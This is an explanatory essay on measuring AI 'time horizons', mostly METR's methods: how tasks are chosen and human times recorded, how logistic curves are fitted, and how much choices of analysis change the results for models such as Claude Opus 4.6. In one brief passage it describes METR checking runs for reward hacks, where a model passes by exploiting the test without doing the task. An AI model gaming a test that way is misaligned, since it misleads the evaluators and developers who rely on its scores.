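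Price is another possible stand-in for a task's difficulty. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs for it, but METR found no significant correlation between the price range and the success of OpenAI's o1 model. Thomas Kwa, who led much of METR's work on time horizons, wrote in METR's 2026 note on the method's limits that he still didn't know why. Until someone explains it, a definition shouldn't use price to represent difficulty.

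### What counts as one task

METR explains the video result by saying that answering questions about a longer video doesn't take more steps. The questions stay about the same length, and a viewer needs only a few moments of footage to answer them. Longer tasks are harder when they have more steps that depend on each other, because each step is another chance to go wrong.

METR counts work as a single task if it is coherent, self-contained and can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them all in an hour. Searching ten million words for one fact is also easy to divide. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier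 repairs.

Suppose a machine has a 95 per cent chance of correctly solving any problem that takes a person an hour. Given forty separate problems, it will solve 38 on average. But if the forty problems are steps in one project, where every step must be right and the machine never corrects a mistake, it will finish the project only 13 per cent of the time (0.95^40). Both jobs take a person forty hours, so someone who counted the separate problems as one task could claim that the machine can do week-long tasks, although it has only done one-hour tasks.

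Some tasks combine parts that can be done separately with parts that can't. A machine summarising Byrnes's 10,000-page book can summarise each chapter separately, but it must then combine those summaries and notice when chapter 90 changes the meaning of chapter 3. The time a human needs to read the whole book is a poor measure of how hard this second step is. A tester can find out how much of a task can be split up by giving it to several people at once. If ten people finish in a tenth of the time without talking to each other, the task is equivalent to ten shorter ones.

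### Can people always split up longer projects?

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo ends his scale at one year because he thinks longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be divided into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole project. He admits that this knowledge often helps people. If he is right, a definition of human-level AI doesn't need tasks longer than a year.

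In mathematics, finding the right way to divide a task into subtasks can be the hardest part. Once a mathematician has found the right chain of intermediate results, proving each one may be routine. A machine that could do every subtask might still be unable to identify them.

Shared context is another difficulty. Epoch AI extends Ngo's kind of reasoning to a conclusion it calls absurd, that if large tasks always split into smaller ones, a machine that could do every one-second task could automate the whole economy. It argues that splitting up the work makes each piece depend on information from the others and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure. For example, answering an email about a possible job takes a few minutes only for someone who already knows whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. Similarly, an email following up on a project is quick to write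 only for someone who knows what people said in an earlier conversation.

A commenter on Ngo's post raised a different objection, that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes much longer than a year, and it isn't clear how to divide that learning. Ten people who each study a tenth of surgery for a year don't add up to one surgeon. Ngo could answer that his definition compares machines with experts who are already trained, so their training time doesn't count. That answer works for existing professions, which have textbooks and examples that a model may have learned from. But the commenter was thinking of new professions, which would have no training data. If machines couldn't learn those, people would still have work to do in them.

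Ngo's claim is most plausible when the parts of a project are mostly independent, as in an encyclopedia with thousands of entries. It is weaker for the design of a new kind of machine, where a decision about one part can force changes to all the others. A definition limited to tasks of up to one year should at least include dividing a large project, keeping its parts consistent and revising the plan when a part fails.

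Nobody has settled what a fair test of very long tasks would be. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require collaboration. A machine with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely alone. None of METR's tasks involves several rounds of interaction with a person, so its results can't show which kind of employee the machine could replace.

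### Messy work and gradable tasks

Even within one domain and at one length, test tasks tend to be tidier than real work. METR tried to measure this with a "messiness" score, which, as Epoch AI describes it, counts how many of 16 features a task has. These are features that might make real work different from a benchmark and affect how well AI performs, such as an environment that changes during the task or success criteria that a program can't fully check.

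METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real economic work. A system with an eight-hour horizon on clean tasks may therefore have a shorter one on messy work. METR's messiness score doesn't show how much shorter, partly because every messy feature adds one point, whether it ruins an agent's work, as a changing environment might, or makes no difference.

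One messy task in *OSWORLD 2.0* is an expense claim. The agent has to match receipts with bank records, find the employee's details in an old report, notice an email that arrives during the work and ask the user about an inconsistency. Across the benchmark, the best system completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks, while leading agents score 79 to 83 per cent on the original OSWorld. The new tasks also take people about 48 times as long as the original ones, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of messiness alone.

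Testers prefer clean tasks partly because a computer can grade them. But developers can use any automatically gradable task for training, where the model attempts it many times and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. Other work gets much less of this kind of training, so using gradable tasks biases a test toward overestimating real-world performance. Kwa argues in METR's note that a gradable test must be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks to avoid this bias, and that such a test is hard to build.

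Benchmark developers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which favours areas where progress is about to happen. Others look for puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines, which can make a machine look worse than it would in a job. Quality control also removes some real work. *OSWORLD 2.0* discarded tasks that remained ambiguous after checking. That is sensible for a test, but many jobs involve working out what an ambiguous request means.

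The number of tasks matters too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original set contained only 14 tasks in that range. Each task makes up 7 per cent of that sample, so a developer could gain a lot by training on similar tasks. The longer trend seems more robust. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set and combined the new results with its old estimates for early models, horizons still doubled every 196 days. A small task set is therefore a bigger problem for judging one system than for estimating a long-run rate of progress.

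### Combining the tasks

Once the tasks are chosen, the definition needs a rule for combining the results. It can require the machine to match people on every task, on average, or on at least a share p of the tasks. The last two rules also need a weight for each task. In this invented example, two offices use the same five tasks but spend different shares of their working time on each. Output is the number of acceptable results the machine produces per day, scaled so that an experienced employee's output is 100.

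| Task | Machine's output | Share of time, sales office | Share of time, purchasing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine emails | 180 | 30% | 10% |
| Reconcile accounts | 150 | 25% | 15% |
| Translate documents | 250 | 20% | 5% |
| Arrange meetings | 90 | 15% | 20% |
| Negotiate prices | 40 | 10% | 50% |

If the machine has to match people on every task, it fails in both offices because of the meetings and the negotiations. By weighted average, it passes in the sales office with 159 and fails in the purchasing office with 91. It matches people on tasks that make up 75 per cent of the sales office's time and 30 per cent of the purchasing office's, so it is human-level only in sales with p = 0.7 and in neither office with p = 0.8.

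An average lets strength in one task make up for weakness in another, which is often misleading. The purchasing office can't replace negotiations with extra translations. If the machine's output in translation rose from 250 to 450, the purchasing average would rise to 101 and the machine would pass, though it still couldn't do half of the office's work. The share rule avoids this because it counts a task only if the machine reaches the standard on it. But it ignores how badly the machine fails on the rest.

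The wording of a definition usually implies a rough rule. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, compares OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" with Wikipedia's "virtually all cognitive tasks". OpenAI's phrase suggests a p just above one half, with the tasks weighted by economic value, and Wikipedia's suggests a p close to 1. Cotra disagreed with the writer Dean Ball, who had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met at least OpenAI's definition. Such disputes are hard to settle when definitions don't state p or the weights.

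Weights also matter within a test set, because many tasks are variations on one another. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian compare three ways to weight them. A family of 16 similar tasks has 16 times the influence of a family with only one if every task counts equally, and the same influence if every family counts equally. METR uses a compromise in which a family's influence grows with the square root of its size, so the larger family counts four times as much. None of these weights reflects how much time people spend on each kind of work. According to Epoch AI, by some measures people can do only about 35 per cent of the US economy's tasks remotely, and software tasks are a smaller share still.

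Requiring a pass on every task avoids the problem of weights, but by the time a machine passed, it could be far ahead of people on some tasks, as the example shows. If developers improve the machine by the same factor at everything until its negotiation output reaches 100, all its outputs rise by a factor of 2.5, so it produces 4.5 times as many emails as a person and 6.25 times as many translations. If they improve it only at the two weak tasks, it still produces 2.5 times as many translations as a person when it qualifies as "human-level", and it could lose that lead only by getting worse at translation.

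The gaps METR measured in 2025 would have led to an even more lopsided result. If all horizons had grown at the same rate, the software horizon would have been 40 to 100 hours when the one for visual computer use reached an hour.

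## Choosing the people and timing their work

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it and what they already know, and few testers have measured it. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) checked the papers behind about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents and found only one, GAIA, with clear human times for each level of difficulty. They wrongly wrote that OSWorld and WebArena, a similar benchmark for websites, report no human times. But if the rest of their check is right, most of the fifteen have no usable times.

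Published times for the same benchmark can also differ. *WebArena* (2023) reports a time of 110 seconds for five computer science graduate students who did a sample of its tasks. *OSWorld* (2024) reports a median of 35 seconds for computer science students who did 100 of WebArena's tasks. The samples were different, and the first figure may be a mean, which a few slow tasks would raise.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark, concludes that its tasks take 1.8 times as long as OSWorld's, but it compares its own average of 201 seconds with OSWorld's median of 112. A significant number of OSWorld's tasks took 900 seconds or more, so OSWorld's average is probably well above its median, and the ratio of the two averages is probably below 1.8.

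### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays people, called baseliners, to do tasks under test conditions so that it can time them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to match baseliners to tasks in their own field but does not always succeed.

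Baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating and throws out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). For HCAST, the main set of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460.

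METR timed the shortest and longest tasks differently. Some tasks take only a second or two, and the usual setup would have added seconds or tens of seconds to each. METR's own employees did these in a web app that started the clock after the general instructions. The longest were seven machine-learning tasks, for which baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the human time at eight hours and based the pass mark on the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

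Some tasks have no reliable measured time. In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers estimated the times of 21 of the 169 tasks, partly from test runs under looser conditions and the times of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of the current set of 228, or about 66 tasks, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Most of the longer tasks have no baseline, according to METR's 2026 note.

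Errors in the human times have little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000. They matter more for judging a single advanced system. If tasks labelled as eight hours actually take people sixteen, a system that completes half of them has a time horizon of sixteen hours, not eight.

### When to start the clock

METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the baseliners often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task timed at ten minutes might therefore involve only two and a half minutes of work.

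*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) excludes reading time from its human task times. Its annotators, graduates in computer science or related fields, read each task in full before starting a stopwatch. Most tasks had at least three annotators, whose times agreed well. That suggests the method is repeatable, but the same people would have had longer times under METR's method, which counts reading time. If machine time runs from receiving the instructions to finishing the result, human time should also include reading the instructions.

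Some testers have to estimate human times because nobody timed the work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of document-writing tasks, estimates them from the editing history of the reference answers. It treats a gap of more than an hour as a break and counts shorter gaps as work. If someone edits from 10:00 to 10:30, has lunch for 50 minutes, and edits again from 11:20 to 11:40, this method records 100 minutes for 50 minutes of work. It also misses any reading before the first edit.

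Counting the actions in a task is not a reliable substitute for timing it. In *OS-Omni*, people needed an average of 46 steps for Android tasks and 89 for macOS tasks, yet the Android tasks took longer, at 207 seconds against 165.

### Failed attempts and averages

Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8. There are at least four ways to turn these results into a human time:

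| Calculation | Human time | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 2 hours | How long does a typical successful person take? |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 2.3 hours | How many hours per task should a manager allow for people who will succeed? |
| Geometric mean, with the failure counted as at least 8 hours | At least 2.8 hours | How long would a typical person from the whole group take if everyone kept going until they succeeded? |
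| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 5 hours | How many paid hours does each success cost? |

A machine that takes two and a half hours has a speed ratio of 0.8 under the first calculation and 2 under the last. If the definition requires a ratio of at least 1, the machine fails under the first two calculations and passes under the others.

METR uses the geometric mean because human times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted AI models' performance better than the arithmetic mean, which would make METR's human times about 25 per cent longer. In a log-normal distribution, that difference implies that about two-thirds of successful people take between half and twice the typical time. The arithmetic mean is still better for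 budgeting, because a hundred tasks like the one in the example would take successful people about 233 hours in total, not 200.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for excluding failures. First, they would have needed many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success rises with time. Second, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

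A failure of this kind gives little information about how long the task takes. If the fourth person had given up after ten minutes, counting those ten minutes as a completion time would have wrongly reduced the geometric mean to about 1.1 hours. Survival analysis, a statistical method for events that may not have happened by the time observation stops, avoids this mistake. It would use the attempt only as evidence that the task takes that person more than ten minutes. According to METR's 2026 note, this method would have made its human times longer. But the method's standard form assumes that people who give up would have needed no longer than those still working at that point, which is doubtful if they gave up because they were stuck.

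Excluding failures also introduces a bias, because people who would have needed a long time are more likely to give up. The remaining times come disproportionately from people who were fast or lucky. This bias is worst for longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore think their times for these tasks may be too short, which would make AI systems look less capable than they are.

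A tester can make failures more informative by changing the instructions. The instructions for *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks, allowed people to give up only if they still had no clear path to a solution after 30 minutes. They also had to complete two simpler trial tasks before taking part. If people follow these rules, a failure means at least half an hour of effort by someone who understood the instructions.

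A speed comparison can be hard to interpret if it includes failed attempts without saying so. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) is unusual in timing both people and agents on the same questions about a large collection of documents. When both had the relevant pages as PDFs, the people took 3.6 times as long on average. But the timing stopped when an answer was submitted, whether or not it was right, and the people were right only 51 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the agents. The figure therefore doesn't show how much longer people needed to answer correctly.

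### Contractors and maintainers

METR's baseliners are skilled, but they are new to each task. To find out how much this matters, METR took five real issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of its own code repositories and split one of them in two. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and asked outside contractors to do the same work. Maintainers then graded the results as they would grade any proposed change to the code. Only four of the six tasks have times for both groups:

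| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. The low end is questionable because a score of 0.25 means the work still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. A finished version would have taken longer. On the other three issues, the ratio was between 14 and 19.

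These ratios may not apply to longer tasks, because all four issues took the maintainers 20 minutes or less. The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, and this difference varied much less than the ratios did. They may have spent about an hour and a quarter getting to know the code and then worked at a fairly normal speed. Four tasks are too few to confirm this, especially since three of them took the maintainers five minutes each.

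Another METR check gave a similar result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software issues, each with an estimate of how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR timed its own baseliners on four issues estimated to take less than 15 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, which is about eight times METR's working figure of 3.9 minutes for that category. On two issues estimated to take one to four hours, baseliners averaged 132 minutes, close to METR's working figure of 120. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to make a large difference to short tasks and a small one to long tasks, though this evidence is also limited.

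A description of a "two-hour task" should therefore say who would take two hours to do it. If a newcomer needs two hours, a maintainer might need 24 minutes (at a ratio of 5), about 7 minutes (at a ratio of 18), or 40 minutes (if the newcomer spends 80 minutes learning the code). The gap is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which METR designed to require little background knowledge. METR advises thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones a new hire or freelancer with little or no context could do in two hours. Confusing newcomers' times with maintainers' times can also shift the date in a forecast.

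The contractors' times were the better guide to what AI could do. METR tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released in 2024, on the same issues. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed every one of about 30 runs. The models' results were roughly what METR would have expected from the contractors' times. However, contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

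*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should compare AI with people who know the codebase, because most software development depends on that knowledge. Choosing tasks that require little context makes the comparison fair but less like a real job. The objection is a good one if the question is whether a machine could replace an experienced employee now, but the time of someone new to the codebase is the right measure for deciding whether to give a self-contained job to a machine or a freelancer.

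### Does preparation count?

The maintainers could fix an issue in five minutes because they had already worked on the code for a long time. Byrnes raised the same problem in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* with the example of Ed Witten, whose one-second answer can rest on years of study. The same goes for a chess grandmaster who looks at a position for one second. Byrnes suggested that a t-AGI comparison should specify that the person starts out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

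His lidar example came from his own work. After a month or two on the new design, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the consequences and possible ways to handle them. He argued that the important ability was the one he had used during those months, not in the second before he answered.

Ngo replied that these are two different tasks. His framework predicts that spending a month on original lidar research requires a 1-month AGI. But he considered it unfair to compare an AI with one expert on the specific questions that expert has been studying, because those questions are selected to suit the expert. Even on lidar in general, he thought GPT-4 would probably know things the expert didn't. Byrnes answered that people's ability to choose which areas to explore is itself important. A test made up only of questions someone else has chosen would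 miss that ability.

Ngo's distinction is useful, but it leaves open how much knowledge a person may bring to a task. At 167 working hours a month, the figure METR uses, two months of study is 334 hours. If Byrnes then answers one question, the human time could be one second or 334 hours, depending on whether the study counts. Dividing the study time among 1,000 questions adds about 20 minutes to each, but then the human time for a question depends on how many others people ask. It is simpler to treat the study as a separate task, such as "learn this design well enough to predict the effects of changing it", and to time that.

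If human time included all of a person's education, almost every professional task would take years, and the measure would no longer distinguish short tasks from long ones. It would also be unfair to count the expert's education but not the machine's training. A reasonable rule is to exclude general training for both and count any preparation specific to the task.

If the person already has task-specific knowledge, the tester can give the machine the relevant documents. This may not be enough, because a project's maintainers know things that nobody has written down. Byrnes also thinks that a model can do things with knowledge from its training that it can't do with text it reads during the task. The tester can instead limit what the person knows. The SWE-bench Verified estimates do this by specifying an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code, which is more specific than "an expert".

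### Laypeople, professionals or the best experts

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools. This group suits tasks that most adults can do, such as planning a trip or summarising a news story. It is much less suitable for specialist work, which is why Ngo preferred experts.

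Timing only the people who succeed can also make laypeople look better than they are. Suppose 100 laypeople and 100 accountants try to value a small company. Four laypeople succeed, with a geometric mean time of six hours, and 90 accountants succeed, with a geometric mean of five. The four laypeople are unusual, and some of them probably have relevant training, but their times alone make laypeople seem almost as fast as accountants. Reports of human times should therefore include the share of people who succeeded, even if the definition doesn't use that share as its standard.

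Average professionals are the natural group to time for questions about jobs, since they are the people an employer would otherwise hire. But professionals vary widely in skill. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make METR's human times too short for average engineers. According to METR's 2026 note, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

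The best experts are the right comparison for a claim that a machine outperforms every human, but their time is the hardest to measure. Suppose a task typically takes professionals two hours, and two-thirds of them take between one and four hours. If times are log-normal, the fastest of four people will typically take about one hour, and the fastest of a hundred about 20 minutes. A machine that takes half an hour would then beat all four people but lose to the fastest of the hundred. Some of the variation is also luck, so the fastest person on one task may not be the fastest on the next. And the best expert may not be fast if they spend extra time checking their work.

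Testers have to be able to recruit the group of people that a definition uses for comparison. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, a report should give the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. If a report calls them experts, it should also name their specific fields. For a time-based definition, the description should include how well they know the particular job. An accountant who already keeps a company's books might value the company in one hour, while an outside accountant might need five. A machine that takes two hours would then be faster than the outside accountant but slower than the company's own.

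## Computing a time horizon from test results

A tester can compute a system's time horizon at any success rate q using only the human time for each task in the set and whether each of the system's runs succeeded.

### Fitting the curve

The tester runs the system several times on each task and marks each run as a success or a failure. METR makes six runs per task. Before these runs, it tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), so that it doesn't tune the setup on the tasks used for the measurement. Afterwards, METR uses automatic checks and human reviewers to look for reward hacks, in which the model passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

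The next step is to fit a curve to the results. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4. METR's method assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the base-2 logarithm of human time rises:

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(human time)

With human time in minutes, α is the system's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. Solving for the human time at which the success rate is q gives the horizon:

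horizon at q = 2^((α − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))) ÷ β)

For q = 0.5, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the formula reduces to 2^(α ÷ β).

In this invented test, a system makes ten runs on each of three tasks:

| Human time | log2 of human time | Successes | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 3.91 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 60 min | 5.91 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 240 min | 7.91 | 2 of 10 | 0.25 | −1.386 |

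The log-odds fall by 1.386 over two doublings, so β is 0.693. They are 0 at 60 minutes, so α is 0.693 × 5.91, or about 4.09. Because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, each doubling of human time halves the odds of success in this example. The curve predicts 80 per cent success at 15 minutes, 67 per cent at 30 minutes, 33 per cent at two hours and 20 per cent at four hours. The 50 per cent horizon is 60 minutes, and the 99 per cent horizon is 36 seconds.

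METR writes the formula as h × (1 ÷ q − 1)^(1 ÷ b), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is the slope for the natural logarithm of human time. This b equals β ÷ 0.693, so it is 1 in the example, and the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of 60 minutes, or 15 minutes. Using 0.693 for b by mistake would give about 8 minutes.

Real results don't lie exactly on a line, and a task with ten successes out of ten has infinite log-odds, so drawing a line through the points by hand doesn't work. Logistic regression, available in any statistics package, finds the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR fits the model separately for each system, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

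METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the horizon is. It draws a random sample of task families, in which a family can appear more than once, then samples tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve again to this sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks in the set. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times.

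### What a 50 per cent success rate means for one task

A system with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had an even chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only 3 per cent of the time.

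The pattern holds for other systems too. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60 per cent of the sets of runs in METR's data would be unanimous if runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right probability for every task. The actual figure is 83 per cent.

This makes retrying less useful than one would expect from the horizon. If a system had an even chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 87.5 per cent of them. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance on the mixed third, it would do so on 62.5 per cent. But someone who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could give those to the system with some confidence, even though the average success rate for tasks of that length is only 50 per cent.

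The same consistency helps when a system has to succeed repeatedly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs in a row would all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 per cent horizon. If the runs were independent, it would be 5.3 times shorter on the curve in the worked example.

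Variation between tasks also makes the 80 per cent horizon ambiguous. It could refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length, or to one drawn at random, which might be impossible for the system. According to Zhao, a reanalysis by Jonas Moss found that this kind of distinction changes the 80 per cent horizon by about a factor of ten. A definition that requires 80 per cent reliability should specify whether the system must achieve that level on each task or only on average.

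### The latest measurements

METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to hours within a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's explanation of GPT-5's results gives 2 hours 17 minutes, a figure from before it enlarged the task set. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the larger set, the new values generally lay within the old intervals.

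Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, using values taken from METR's data file in October 2026. METR's first estimate was almost the same, but its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

METR reports a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and notes that the estimate is twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. He thinks the interval is too wide for anyone to tell whether the apparent acceleration is real. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

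On 8 May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. METR also didn't consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

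Such tasks are closer to much of the work that a definition of human-level AI should cover, but they are harder to put on the curve. Each run has to be scored as a success or failure, so someone has to decide how good the result of an open-ended task must be to pass. For example, a tester who required a more original evaluation would lower the success rate and therefore the horizon.

### Why 16 hours is the limit

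To estimate a 50 per cent horizon, a tester needs tasks the system usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. The set METR used before November had too few long tasks that the best systems usually failed. When METR introduced the set, it reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. None took more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated.

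When a system completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. Suppose a system's fitted success rate is 80 per cent on 16-hour tasks, and it was tested on nothing longer. Its 50 per cent horizon is 109 hours if the slope β is 0.5, 64 hours if β is 0.693, and 42 hours if β is 1. The slope is estimated entirely from tasks of 16 hours or less, which may be a poor guide to how the system would do on a two-week project.

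This also explains why the upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end. Many tasks in the data show that the model can handle work of several hours, but few could show the longest work it can handle.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how strongly a lack of long tasks can affect a result. It measures how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers without first writing out its reasoning, so its horizons aren't comparable with METR's. On the short-answer tasks in the original set, Astra's horizon was 150 minutes. Astra had saturated ten of the shorter benchmarks, so the analysis balanced them with ten imaginary benchmarks with human times of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

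The score of zero is an assumption, so 19 minutes isn't necessarily the better estimate. But the estimate changed a lot even though Astra's actual results were the same in both calculations. A claim that a system's horizon exceeds some length is much easier to support if the task set includes plenty of tasks longer than that.

### How the analysis affects the result

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own method. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR then tested how much other reasonable changes would affect the results, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task set:

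| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

If a definition required an eight-hour horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass in the first two rows and fail in the other three.

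The second row is strange because better results shorten the model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even an occasional failure there fits it badly, and the regression compensates by making the whole curve shallower. If most of the data lie below the horizon, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

Suppose a system succeeds 8 times out of 10 on a two-hour task and 5 times out of 10 on an eight-hour task. Its 50 per cent horizon is then 8 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 2 hours, and the fitted curve predicts 99.8 per cent success on a one-minute task. If the tester adds a one-minute task and the system carelessly fails it once in ten runs, the 50 per cent horizon rises to about 21 hours and the 80 per cent horizon falls to about 24 minutes. The effect is much smaller with a couple of hundred tasks, but it doesn't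 disappear.

METR tried about a dozen alternatives to its curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope β for every system predicted them best, which suggests that a separate slope for each system mostly adds noise.

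The third row of the table depends largely on a handful of tasks. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50 per cent horizons by no more than 5 to 10 per cent. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 per cent, almost entirely because of its high scores on RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. It succeeded every time on one of these tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded.

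A developer could train a model on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't done so with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model also does well on other tasks that involve making something run better or faster. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, the drop isn't a sign of cheating, but the horizon of nearly 12 hours is weaker evidence that the model can do work of that length in general.

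METR is least sure about the problem of errors in the human times. It estimates that 80 per cent of single attempts by baseliners are within a factor of about three of a task's true human time, and that 80 per cent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which tends to lengthen the horizons of systems near the top of the range.

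METR can't remove these errors, so it made versions of the data with extra random errors in the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. The fourth row of the table gives the result. The estimate is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. For the best models, METR can't rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere between 0 and 60 per cent.

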